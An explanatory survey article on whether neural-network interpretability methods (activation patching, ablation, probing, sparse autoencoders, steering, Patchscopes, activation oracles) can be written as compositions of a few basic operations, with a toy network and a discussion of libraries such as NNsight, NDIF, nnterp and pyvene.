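# Can Interpretability Methods Be Unified as Compositions of a Few Basic Operations?

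## What do interpretability methods do, and what would unifying them mean?

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers have built dozens of methods, most of them developed separately, with their own vocabulary and standards of success. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) criticizes the field for having "little unity". According to the paper, most studies improvise their evaluations and share no theoretical foundation, which makes techniques hard to compare. Several groups have tried to unify the methods by showing that they are combinations of a few simple operations, or cases of a single theory.

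### Inside a network

A neural network takes in text, images or sound as lists of numbers and transforms them in stages, called layers, into another list of numbers. In a language model, the final numbers are scores for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. One full calculation from input to output is a forward pass, or run. The weights are numbers that are set during training and then stay the same for every input. The activations are the intermediate results, which the network computes anew on each run. An activation can be a single number or a vector (an ordered list of numbers). A site is a particular layer, token position and component where a researcher can read or change an activation.

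Most current language models are transformers. A transformer layer contains an attention block, whose parallel units (attention heads) move information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, often called an MLP, which works on each token separately. For every token the model carries a vector from layer to layer, known as the residual stream, and the blocks add to this vector without replacing it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update in two lines, leaving out some rescaling steps:

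x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Here x is the stream as it enters the layer and x_next is the stream as it leaves. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the stream as a shared communication channel. Each component reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back. What a component adds in layer 3 can therefore affect a component in layer 20 without passing through the components in between. Researchers talk about a component's "contribution" because the final vector is a sum and each component supplies one term, although the later terms depend on the earlier ones.

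Real networks have far too many activations to follow by hand, so a toy network is useful for checking claims about methods. It has four hidden values, h1 to h4, and one output:

y = 3·h1 + 2·h1·h2 + min(h3, 1)

In normal runs h4 copies h1, and the output never uses h4. The run to study has h = (1, 1, 2, 1), which gives y = 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. The reference values, which represent a variable's absence when measuring its contribution, are all 0 and give y = 0. Each unusual feature of the formula mimics something in real networks. The product makes the effects of h1 and h2 depend on each other. The minimum puts a ceiling on h3, whose value of 2 is already above it. And h4 holds accurate information that doesn't affect the output.

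### Six families of method

Attribution methods take one run of a model and one output number, and give each input feature (such as a word or pixel) or internal component a score meant to measure how much it contributed to that number. Many use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an input or internal value changes slightly. Many also need a reference value, because a contribution is measured relative to one.

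Probing starts with the activations at one site over many runs and a label for each run, such as whether the sentence is in the past tense. The researcher trains a probe, a small model that is often just a weighted sum, to predict the label from the activations, then measures its accuracy. High accuracy means that someone could extract the property from that site, but not that the network uses it. Zhang and colleagues repeat this caution several times.

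Activation patching requires two runs of a model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations (the source run). The researcher then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one site with its saved value (the base run), and measures the scores for "Rome" and "Paris". The two prompts share the same language and grammar, so if overwriting a site changes the answer, the activation there must depend on the landmark.

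Ablation also overwrites an activation, but with a value meant to remove the site's information: zero, an average over many inputs, or a random sample. Researchers measure the resulting damage to find out whether a behaviour depends on the site. Ablation is less selective than patching because it disturbs everything the site holds, including both the language of the sentence and the landmark.

Dictionary learning is motivated by a suspicion that neurons, the individual coordinates of an activation vector, are the wrong units of meaning, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers collect many unlabelled activations and train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to approximate each one as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Training penalises reconstruction error and the total size of the coefficients, and the penalty on size pushes most coefficients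 to zero. According to Zhang and colleagues, the set usually has 16 to 128 times as many directions as the activation has coordinates. Each direction is a candidate feature, and researchers hope the features will show which concepts the network uses.

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations during a run to change its behaviour, for instance to make it more polite or less likely to refuse. Researchers often compute the vector by subtracting the activations under one condition from those under a contrasting one. They use steering both to control a model and to test whether a direction in activation space has the effect they suspect. In practice, researchers also combine different families of methods. For example, *Negative Before Positive* (2026) uses patching to find the layer that matters most for a behaviour and then extracts its steering vectors from that layer.

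### One name for several operations

Patching, ablation and steering are all interventions, meaning deliberate changes to a run, and published papers do not distinguish them cleanly. The least consistent term is "activation patching". In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature and found that some researchers use it only for copying a value from another run, others include ablation, and one group allows the saved value to pass through an arbitrary function first, which is closer to steering. They propose using "activation patch" for any intervention on a hidden vector and "interchange intervention" for the copying operation. The 2023 preprint of the paper instead proposes treating the two terms as synonyms.

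Other authors distinguish patching from ablation differently. Heimersheim and Nanda contrast the two in their introduction but later count zero and mean ablation among the patching techniques. In the most recent survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026), patching "relies on ablation", and copying from another input is a variety of ablation called "interchange ablation". *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) uses "mean patching" for what most people call mean ablation. An appendix to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, among other things, that the paper's "edge resample ablation" is an earlier team's "path patching".

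Different operations can give different answers about the same model, so unifying them takes more than a glossary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for an idealised model in which several components jointly push a yes-or-no decision, that patching any one component can flip the decision while ablating any one of them cannot. In the constructed case, each ablation moves the decision score by 1/2, and a flip takes more than 1. A patch can move the score further because it can replace a component's push with one in the opposite direction, whereas an ablation only removes the push. Someone who ran only the patches would therefore conclude that every component is decisive, while someone who ran only the ablations would conclude that each is dispensable. This disagreement doesn't depend on experimenter error, though the theorem covers only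 ablations that edit weights, not those that edit activations.

Even the narrow copying operation leaves choices open. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) studied how the language model GPT-2 XL recalls facts such as the city of the Eiffel Tower. They corrupted the prompt either by adding random noise to the numbers that encode the landmark or by swapping in a different landmark. They then restored feed-forward activations from the intact run, five layers at a time. Noise produced a clear peak in the effect around layer 16, but the peak almost disappeared with the swap. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the network into states that don't occur in ordinary use, though they don't call the noise results illusory. Nearly anyone would call both experiments activation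 patching, so a reader who knew only the name would expect their results to agree.

### What "unified" can mean

A claim to have unified interpretability methods can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that the methods can share a notation or program. *MURANO* (2026) presents a software library whose public interface covers recording, attribution, patching, attention analysis, steering, SAE analysis and probing, as steps that researchers can chain together. Intervention graphs also offer a common format, storing an experiment as extra nodes and edges attached to the network's computation graph. Sharing a notation or program makes experiments easier to repeat, and it makes differences between procedures that are all called "patching" visible in the code. But running two methods in the same library doesn't imply any relation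 between their results.

A reduction is the stronger claim that one method is a special case of another, or an approximation to it. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) presents existing methods as special cases of a general operation, which takes an activation from one run, applies a function f to it, and writes the result into a run that may use another prompt, layer or model. If f always returns zero, the operation is zero ablation. If f leaves the activation unchanged and the operation writes it into the final layer of the same model on the same prompt, the operation is the logit lens, which converts intermediate activations directly into next-token scores.

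Attribution patching is an example of approximation. It estimates the effect of a patch by multiplying the gradient at a site by the difference between the source and base activations:

change in output ≈ gradient · (source value − base value)

According to Cirillo and colleagues, the approximation needs two forward passes and one backward pass (which computes the gradients) to cover all sites, while exact patching needs a separate forward pass for each site. Reducing a method to a special case of another deserves more trust than reducing it to an approximation, because a special case holds by definition and an approximation holds only while the error stays small. Zhang and colleagues state that the error here grows with the square of the change, so the approximation can be inaccurate when the two runs differ greatly.

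The third possibility is that methods share a target. Two methods may look nothing alike and still measure the same quantity, as a thermometer and an infrared camera both measure temperature. Mueller and colleagues propose the indirect effect as a candidate, defined as how much a measure of the output changes from an ordinary run when one internal component is set to some other value. If two methods disagree, at least one of them is wrong if they target the same quantity, but both may be right if their targets differ. Knowing that both measure an indirect effect doesn't quite settle which case applies, because the definition leaves the other value open. It can be zero, an average or a value from another input, and each choice defines a different quantity. Probing and dictionary learning, which Mueller and colleagues class as correlational, do not measure an indirect effect at all.

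### How to judge a unifying proposal

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) collects, for use in interpretability, the criteria that philosophers of science have long debated for comparing theories. The paper uses them to judge explanations of networks, but three of them also apply, with little change, to frameworks for interpretability methods.

One criterion is coverage, or how many methods the proposal includes. More is better, other things being equal, but a bare list of methods would also cover them all without unifying them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formal definition of unification is stricter. An explanation unifies a set of observations to the extent that it makes their joint probability higher than the product of their separate probabilities. Applied to methods, this means that the result of one experiment should help predict the result of the next.

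Economy is the test of how few parts the proposal needs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that counting parts can mislead, because a simple thing and a very complicated thing each count as one. For example, the function f in Patchscopes counts as one part, but it may be the identity, a fitted linear map, or something more complex that brings in outside data. It can therefore contain much of what distinguishes one method from another. A framework whose only operation was "apply any function to any activation" would have perfect coverage with only one part, but we would learn nothing from it. Economy therefore has to account for how much freedom each part allows as well as the number of parts.

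That leaves novelty, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call fruitfulness. A theory has it if it succeeds on cases that nobody used to build it. One form of novelty is producing new methods, and Patchscopes does well here. Ghandeharioun and colleagues chose new prompts to write activations into, which gave them a way to extract facts without training data. This method significantly outperforms probing on six of twelve tasks and performs comparably on five others. A rarer form of novelty is correctly predicting which existing methods will agree. For the toy network, this would mean using the formula for y and the rule that h4 copies h1 to work out in advance which methods will treat h4 as important and which will give it no importance.

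## Can each method be written as a short sequence of basic operations?

Six operations are enough to write out most interpretability methods:

- Read: save the value at a site during a run.
- Write: replace the value at a site, or add something to it, and let the run continue.
- Change coordinates: re-express a vector as a different set of numbers, such as how strongly each SAE feature is present.
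- Differentiate: find how fast an output changes as the value at a site changes.
- Fit: choose the numbers that make some error as small as possible over a set of examples.
- Compare: measure how far apart two results are.

No single paper contains this whole working list. Reading, writing and comparing correspond to the recording, intervention and evaluation steps in *MURANO*. Changing coordinates comes from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan, Johnson and colleagues, 2018), which combined attribution with a technique for regrouping neurons. Differentiating and fitting come from *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025), which found gradients and fitted linear models in three branches of research. Other divisions are possible. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*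 (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) uses only three verbs for what a person can do with a network's internals: inspect, steer and edit.

The methods in the table can also use ordinary arithmetic, such as subtraction and multiplication, which isn't counted as a basic operation. Averaging counts as fitting, because the average of several vectors is the vector with the smallest total squared distance to them.

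| Method | Sequence | What the researcher still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | read in the source run → write into the base run → compare outputs | site, source input, output measure |
| Zero ablation | write zero → compare outputs | site, output measure |
| Mean ablation | read over many runs → fit (average) → write → compare outputs | site, dataset, output measure |
| Gradient attribution | read → differentiate → multiply by the distance from a reference value | reference value, output number |
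| Probe | read over many runs → fit to labels → compare predictions with labels | site, labels, type of probe |
| SAE | read over many runs → fit → change coordinates | site, dataset, number of directions, size penalty |
| Steering | read under two conditions → fit (average each) → subtract → write by addition | site, contrasting examples, strength |
| Logit lens | read → change coordinates to token scores | layer |
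| Patchscope | read → change coordinates (optional) → write into another run → read the output | target prompt, position, layer and model |

Some methods can be written correctly in more than one way. The logit lens, for example, can be written as either of two operations that give the same numbers. *MURANO* implements it as a change of coordinates, by applying the model's final rescaling and output matrix to an intermediate activation. Ghandeharioun and colleagues treat it as a write into the final layer.

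### What a sequence leaves open

A sequence produces a result only after the researcher has chosen a site, a reference value or source run, the coordinates, the data and a measure of the output. In the toy network, patching h1 from a source run where h1 = 0 lowers y from 6 to 1, while patching it from a run where h1 = 2 raises y to 11. The choice of coordinates can matter just as much. Setting h1 to zero lowers y by 5 and setting h2 to zero lowers it by 2, so both appear to contribute. But a researcher could equally describe h1 and h2 by their sum, 2, and their difference, 0. Setting the sum to zero while leaving the difference alone lowers y by 5, and setting the difference to zero changes nothing, so only the sum appears to contribute.

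*MURANO* tests GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences. In one, Mary and John go shopping and John hands a drink to someone, whose name should come next. *MURANO* measures the score for the right name ("Mary") minus the score for the wrong one ("John"). A patching experiment replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output on a corrupted prompt. The three heads whose replacement lowered the difference most were the "name movers" that an earlier study had identified. A second experiment replaced the outputs of all three with averages, and the difference barely changed, from 3.484 to 3.520. Both experiments write to heads and compare outputs, but they write different values. The patching experiment also held every other attention head at its original output, so that no other head could compensate.

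The chosen site can be smaller than a whole head. A head's queries help determine which tokens it attends to, and its values determine what it copies from them. Sending a corrupted signal into the queries lowered the score for two of the name movers, by 28.9% and 22.8% of the gap between the intact and corrupted runs, and raised it by 4.9% for the third. Sending it into the values had no measurable effect.

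### Is the list as short as it could be?

"Differentiate" is the obvious candidate for removal, because smaller and smaller writes give estimates that approach the derivative. In the toy network, raising h1 from 1 to 1.01 raises y from 6 to 6.05, and dividing 0.05 by 0.01 gives the derivative, 5. But differentiating takes less computation. For an activation with 4,096 coordinates, estimating the derivatives with small writes takes 4,096 extra runs, whereas one backward pass computes them all. Zhang, Han and colleagues describe the same saving for input features.

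"Write" is harder to remove, because replacing a large write with derivatives still requires other writes. Adding up derivatives along a path does recover the large write's effect. As h3 rises from 0 to 2, y rises at a rate of 1 until h3 reaches 1 and then stops rising. The total rise is 1, which is also how much y falls when a researcher writes 0 into h3. But finding the derivative at h3 = 0.5 requires setting h3 to 0.5, which is a write.

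The reduction of "differentiate" to "write" covers only true gradients, but some attribution methods use numbers that only resemble them. Olah and colleagues studied GoogLeNet, an image classifier with "max pooling" steps that pass on only the largest of several values. A tiny write to any of the smaller values has no effect, so their true derivative is zero. To reduce noise in their pictures, Olah and colleagues instead shared the gradient among all the values in proportion to their size. No small write to GoogLeNet would reproduce the resulting scores.

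Fitting also breaks down into smaller steps. To train a probe by gradient descent, a computer compares its predictions with the labels, differentiates the error with respect to the probe's weights, writes slightly better weights, and repeats. Changing coordinates is just a calculation on a saved value. For an SAE, as Cirillo and colleagues write it, the calculation is

h = max(0, W_enc·x + b_enc)

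x̂ = W_dec·h + b_dec

where x is the activation, h holds the feature strengths, x̂ is the approximate reconstruction, and fitting has supplied the matrices W and the constants b.

This leaves reading, writing and ordinary computation. *MURANO*'s code comes close to this, since it represents an intervention as any function that takes an activation and its address and returns a replacement. The shorter list covers just as many methods, but it is nearly useless for telling them apart because all their differences end up in the computation. An unrestricted f weakens Patchscopes for the same reason. The six-item list isn't minimal, but its extra items show what a method requires. Fitting needs a dataset and sometimes labels, and differentiating needs access to a network's gradients.

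### Earlier attempts at a common vocabulary

Olah and colleagues combine three techniques that researchers had mostly studied in isolation. Feature visualisation generates an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. Attribution estimates how much parts of the network contribute to its output, and Olah and colleagues also apply it between hidden layers. Matrix factorisation finds groups of neurons and image positions that tend to be active together. The resulting "grammar" describes visual interfaces in which each element displays some content, such as activations or attributions, in some style, such as generated images or a chart. The content belongs to a layer, which the designer divides into "atoms" (neurons, positions or groups). Further operations can filter the content or project it onto another layer. For a photograph of a Labrador, one interface shows that the network detected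 floppy ears and how much this contributed to the answer "Labrador retriever".

The working list can express all three techniques. Feature visualisation is a fit that adjusts the input image. Matrix factorisation and SAEs both follow the sequence read, fit, change coordinates, but they have nearly opposite purposes. The difference lies entirely in the choices that the sequence leaves open. Olah and colleagues' factorisation condenses the neurons active on one image into a few groups, and forms new groups for each new image. An SAE learns a single, much larger set of directions from many inputs.

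Because the grammar is about display, none of its three techniques tests an explanation by changing a hidden activation. Olah and colleagues say the attribution method could be replaced with almost any other. That is reasonable for designing an interface, but attribution methods that disagree would give the user different explanations. They also say their set of building blocks is incomplete and suggest adding training examples and model parameters.

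Patchscopes, by contrast, is built around writing. Ghandeharioun and colleagues specify where an activation comes from with four parameters: a source prompt S, a position i, a model M and a layer ℓ. Five more say where it goes: a target prompt T, a position i*, a function f, a model M* and a layer ℓ*. The operation is

activation at (T, i*, M*, ℓ*) ← f(activation at (S, i, M, ℓ))

Besides the logit lens and zero ablation, this recovers the tuned lens, which also writes into the final layer but uses a fitted linear map plus a constant as f. It also recovers causal tracing by making the target prompt a noisy copy of the source prompt. The table of settings has only "N/A" for probing. A probe can resemble f, since both may be fitted linear maps, but its output is a label that nobody writes back into a network.

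One of the new target prompts contains several names followed by descriptions, and ends with a placeholder for the activation. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used it on the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales". The model generated "Country in the United Kingdom" when given the activation from the first two layers, and described Diana herself when given the activation from layer 6.

The comparison with probes is less clear than the reported accuracies suggest. On naming a company's chief executive, the Patchscope scored 47.8% and the probe 5.0%. But the Patchscope counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in 20 generated tokens for at least one target layer, whereas the probe's top choice had to be right. Half of the twelve tasks also had fewer than 40 examples, which is very few for training a probe. In addition, the later layers can add knowledge that the activation lacks. If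 the activation identifies only Microsoft, they may supply the name of its chief executive. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the model can decode the information from the activation, not that the activation stores all of it.

Zhang, Han and colleagues divide methods differently, by whether they attribute to input features, training examples or internal components. They argue that all three kinds use the same techniques. Perturbation changes something and measures the effect, which is write, then compare. Gradient methods estimate such effects from derivatives. Linear approximation fits a weighted sum that predicts the output based on which parts are present. LIME does this for input features, COAR for components and Datamodels for training examples. Linear approximation hardly counts as a separate technique, because it consists of many perturbations followed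 by a fit. Zhang, Han and colleagues themselves note that LIME can also count as a perturbation method.

Zhang, Han and colleagues present the empty cells in their table of methods as ideas for research. For example, researchers have used second derivatives to study input features and training examples, but the table lists no such method for components. These ideas are only modestly novel, because an empty cell identifies a method that nobody has built, or that the table has missed, without showing whether it would work or agree with those in neighbouring cells. Zhang, Han and colleagues also concede that SAEs fall outside their three techniques, which don't include a change of coordinates. An SAE redefines the components before anyone attributes anything to them.

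### Training data

Leave-one-out attribution removes one training example, retrains the model, and compares the outputs of the two models. This is still a write followed by a comparison, but the write changes the dataset and each "run" is an entire training process. With n examples, the method requires n retrainings. A version based on Shapley values, which averages an example's effect over all the groups of examples it could join, involves 2ⁿ possible training sets. Influence functions avoid retraining by estimating the effect from first and second derivatives, so differentiation again replaces a computationally intensive write. According to Zhang, Han and colleagues, researchers have scaled such gradient-based methods to language models with 52 billion parameters.

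The list can cover these methods if "site" includes training examples and "run" includes training. That stretches both words, but it makes it easy to see a weakness these methods share with ablation. If a dataset contains two copies of an example, deleting one may change very little, so both will look unimportant. The same happens when a researcher ablates one of two components that can each do the other's job. The broader definitions also match how researchers work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, covers training-data attribution because researchers increasingly use a network's internals to form a hypothesis about where a behaviour came from, and then check it against the training data.

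### Weights instead of activations

Another group of methods decomposes a network's weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposed splitting them into components that add up to the original weights, with only a few in use on any given input. Many unrelated sets of components have the same sum, so the method also has to test which components the network needs. It does this by ranking the components with gradient-based scores and training the top few to reproduce the network's output without the rest, as *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) explains.

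Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a more demanding version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split each weight matrix W into simple pieces:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far the incoming activation extends along one direction, V, and produces an output along another, U. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. During training, an adversarial search finds ways to damage the output as much as possible by ablating supposedly unnecessary pieces, and training adjusts the pieces to limit that damage. An earlier method used random ablations, which might miss the harmful combinations.

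All six operations have a counterpart here, but they no longer form a short sequence. Fitting this decomposition requires writing to the network, comparing outputs and differentiating at every training step, whereas fitting an SAE requires only saved activations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes another arrangement, in which the fit reconstructs gradients instead of weights.

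The pieces also often don't correspond to a familiar site. In attention layers they typically span several heads, so patching one head at a time would affect only part of a piece. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that working with weights makes it easier to edit a model predictably, and as a proof of concept they manually rewrote a part of the model involved in predicting emotions.

### Descriptions in words

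Several recent methods use a language model to describe activations. Huang and colleagues distinguish them by how the describing model receives the activation and by what training, if any, it has had. Patchscopes needs no training. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models on about a million examples to answer questions about activations. They add each activation v to the describing model's own activation h at a placeholder token, after giving it the same length as h:

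h_new = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. The sequence is read, write by addition, then read the answer. This is nearly a Patchscope with a trained target model, and Karvonen and colleagues describe Patchscopes as untrained oracles. One of their tests used models that had learned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

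Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. One describes an activation in a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training reduces the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version:

error = ‖h − rebuild(describe(h))‖²

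The sequence is the same as for an SAE (read, fit, change coordinates), with sentences in place of feature strengths. The rebuilt activations account for 60–80% of the variation in the originals. Editing the sentences can also steer the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", the description of its activation mentioned rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to mention a mouse, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

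Here "change coordinates" covers a very large step, because the describing model has extensive knowledge and can guess. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that successful rebuilding shows only that a description is enough to identify the activation, not that it is true. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests a version that receives activations from 12 consecutive positions. Its descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive input tokens. A model given only the last 12 input tokens, and no description, could account for 64% of the variation, compared with about 80% for the autoencoder. Copying the input could therefore account for much of the score, although this version did no worse than the ordinary one on most of the paper's final tests of whether descriptions are informative. Fraser-Taliente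 and colleagues did find that deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to verify individual claims.

Activation oracles have a similar problem. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks from earlier work, descriptions of activations provided nothing that the describing model couldn't get from the input. A fair "compare" step therefore needs a control model that is given the input but no activations. This objection applies less to the secret-word test, because the word never appears in the prompt.

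## How do software libraries express many methods as edits to one computation?

To run any of these sequences, a researcher has to insert code between a network's steps. The usual tool is a hook, a small function that PyTorch (a popular neural network toolkit) calls whenever the network reaches a chosen layer. A hook can save the layer's output or replace it. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) argue that hooks tie an experiment to the code and hardware that run the model, which becomes a burden as models grow. They describe the experiment separately, as an intervention graph that a program attaches to the model when the model runs. Their library, NNsight, builds these graphs, and a service called NDIF (the National Deep Inference Fabric) runs them on large models that many researchers share.

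### A patch as a graph

The model is a graph, C, with two kinds of node. Variable nodes hold values, such as activations, and operation nodes compute new values from them. Edges run from variables to the operations that use them, and from operations to the variables they produce. In the toy network, h1, h2 and h3 are variables. Separate operations compute 3·h1, 2·h1·h2 and min(h3, 1), and another adds the results to give y.

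An experiment adds a second graph, C′, with variables and operations of its own. A getter is an edge from a variable in C to an operation in C′, so it takes a value out of the model. A setter is an edge from a variable in C′ to an operation in C, so it puts a value back in. If V and A are the model's variables and operations, and V′ and A′ are the experiment's, then

getters ⊆ V × A′

setters ⊆ V′ × A

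which means that every getter pairs a member of V with a member of A′, and every setter pairs a member of V′ with a member of A.

Suppose a researcher patches h1 from a source run in which h1 = 0. C now contains both runs. A getter takes h1 from the source run to an operation in C′ that copies it, and setters deliver the copy to every operation in the base run that uses h1. As before, y falls from 6 to 1. Because each setter leads to a particular operation, the researcher can also give the new value to only one of them. Sending the 0 only to the operation that computes 3·h1 gives y = 3, and sending it only to the one that computes 2·h1·h2 gives y = 4. Path patching is this kind of experiment, because it changes what one component receives from another without changing what the rest of the network receives.

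Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues run two prompts, one about the Colosseum and one about the Louvre, together in one batch through Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. At an early layer, a getter takes the activation at the last token of the Colosseum's name, and a setter writes it over the activation at the last token of the Louvre's. The model then places the Louvre in Rome. In NNsight, this patch is one line of code that assigns one part of the layer's output to another.

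### What the no-cycle rule forbids

The combined graph must not contain a cycle, because a run computes each value once, in order. A value from a late layer therefore cannot determine what the researcher writes into an earlier layer in the same run.

In the toy network, an example would be setting h1 equal to y. With h2 = 1 and h3 = 2, the output is y = 5·h1 + 1, so this gives y = 5y + 1. The solution is y = −1/4, but a single pass through the network would not find it. Setting h1 to y/5 gives y = y + 1, which has no solution. Two runs avoid the problem, because the first gives y = 6 and writing 6 into h1 in the second gives y = 31. A Patchscope can likewise write a late activation into an early layer because the activation comes from a different run.

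Read literally, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' condition is stricter than necessary. It forbids any path from an operation that receives a setter to a variable that feeds a getter. Zeroing one layer and then saving a later layer's output creates such a path but no cycle, because the zero doesn't depend on the saved value. The first example in the library's current documentation, NDIF's *nnsight*, does this with GPT-2.

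### Ablations, gradients and probes

Zero ablation needs no getter, because C′ contains only the constant 0, which a setter writes into the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues set three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to 10 in the same way, and the model then continues "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth". Mean ablation needs a getter in each run that contributes to the average, and C′ computes the average.

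Computing a gradient requires a backward pass, from the output towards the input. NNsight attaches a hook to the chosen activation, and when the backward pass reaches that activation, its gradient becomes a node like any other. Attribution patching then needs only getters for activations and their gradients. Researchers can also write to gradients. An example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues sets one layer's gradient to zero and doubles another's. NNsight can therefore express methods that alter gradients, like the one Olah and colleagues used on GoogLeNet.

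A probe has getters but no setters, so it cannot create a cycle or change the model's output. The training loop belongs to C′. In one code example, the "probe" is a linear map that learns to predict the output of one layer of Llama 3.1 405B from the output of the previous layer. This training loop, including the updates to the probe's weights, runs on NDIF's computers, and the researcher receives the trained probe.

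### Sending the experiment to the model

The version of NNsight that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe uses deferred execution. Each line of the researcher's code adds nodes to the graph, with placeholders for values that do not exist yet. When the block of code ends, NNsight attaches the graph to the model, runs both, and returns the values the researcher marked for saving. Because the experiment is data until the run starts, NNsight can serialise it (convert it into text), and the researcher can then store it, compare it with earlier versions or send it to another computer. Setting "remote=True" sends it to NDIF.

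NDIF keeps models loaded, which saves most of the waiting. Preparing Llama 3.1 70B took 43.6 seconds on a computing cluster and 0.7 seconds through NDIF, although the patching experiment itself was slightly slower through NDIF, at 2.4 seconds against 2.0. NDIF also saves time by running the experiment where the model is hosted. Petals, an earlier system for sharing large models, has to send activations to the researcher's computer and back each time the researcher changes them. The two systems took similar times for ordinary runs, but NDIF was much faster at patching.

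The separation makes results easier to reproduce, because a second team can run the same stored experiment on the same hosted model without rebuilding the software around it. It also gives people access to larger models than they could run themselves. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, although much better open models existed.

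NNsight has changed considerably since then. NDIF published version 0.8.4 in November 2026, and it works with any PyTorch model, including image generators. Experiments no longer run as graphs. NDIF's *nnsight* documentation for version 0.6.2 explains that the library captures the researcher's code and runs it in a separate thread, which pauses until the model produces each value it needs. The code then works on real values instead of placeholders. A stricter rule about order has replaced the no-cycle rule. Code that reads layer 5 and then layer 2 contains no cycle, but it fails because the model has already passed layer 2. To carry a value back to an earlier layer, the researcher groups two runs in a "session" and writes the value into the second run.

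NDIF is now running. NSF, the US government's science foundation, announced $9 million for Northeastern University to establish it. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service runs on the Delta supercomputer in Illinois and is open to researchers and educational users with a US affiliation or collaborator. It is free for them, and its models include several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, according to NDIF's *Get Started*. Users can also have other models loaded on demand, according to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could offer the same access without revealing their models' weights, but their own service depends on open weights and does not cover proprietary models.

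### When the names change

A stored experiment is reproducible only while the names in its code still refer to the same values. In NNsight's documentation for version 0.6.2, the code that zeroes a GPT-2 layer first takes item 0 of the layer's output, because the output contains several objects and the activations come first. In version 0.8.4, the output is just the activations, so item 0 is the first prompt in the batch. The old code would still work on a single prompt, but with several prompts it would zero only the first, without an error message.

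Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, reports that a similar change to the Qwen and Llama models in HuggingFace's library caused silent errors on a larger scale, affecting many interpretability experiments. Dumas's nnterp library is a thin layer on top of NNsight that gives corresponding parts the same names in more than 50 model variants. When it loads a model, it checks, among other things, that attention weights sum to 1 and that interventions affect the output. These checks caught the HuggingFace change on its first day, though Dumas describes them as sanity checks that may miss subtler errors.

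TransformerLens, an older library, gets its uniform names by reimplementing each model, which can introduce small numerical differences from the original. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes a newer tool with 34 standard points for reading and writing. Lin compared its outputs on more than 50 models with those of other tools and found several cases where the other tools were wrong.

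Standard names for model components make it practical to repeat one experiment on many models. But these names identify corresponding places in the architecture, and the fifth layer of GPT-2 may not have the same function as the fifth layer of Llama.

### Storing the intervention instead of the program

The basic unit of *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) is the intervention. An experiment is a configuration, a short list giving the layer, component and type of each intervention. One type replaces an activation, another adds to it, and another only collects it, for instance to train a probe. The researcher then supplies the base input, any source inputs and the token positions. Researchers can publish the configuration with the altered model.

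Entries can be combined. In one example, the base prompt is "The capital of Spain is", and the sources are "The language of Spain is" and "The capital of Italy is". Wu and colleagues copy the activations at "language" and "Italy" from the source runs and write both into the base run. "Italian" then appears among the model's top five next tokens. It also appears there when they patch one source run into the other and then patch the result into the base run.

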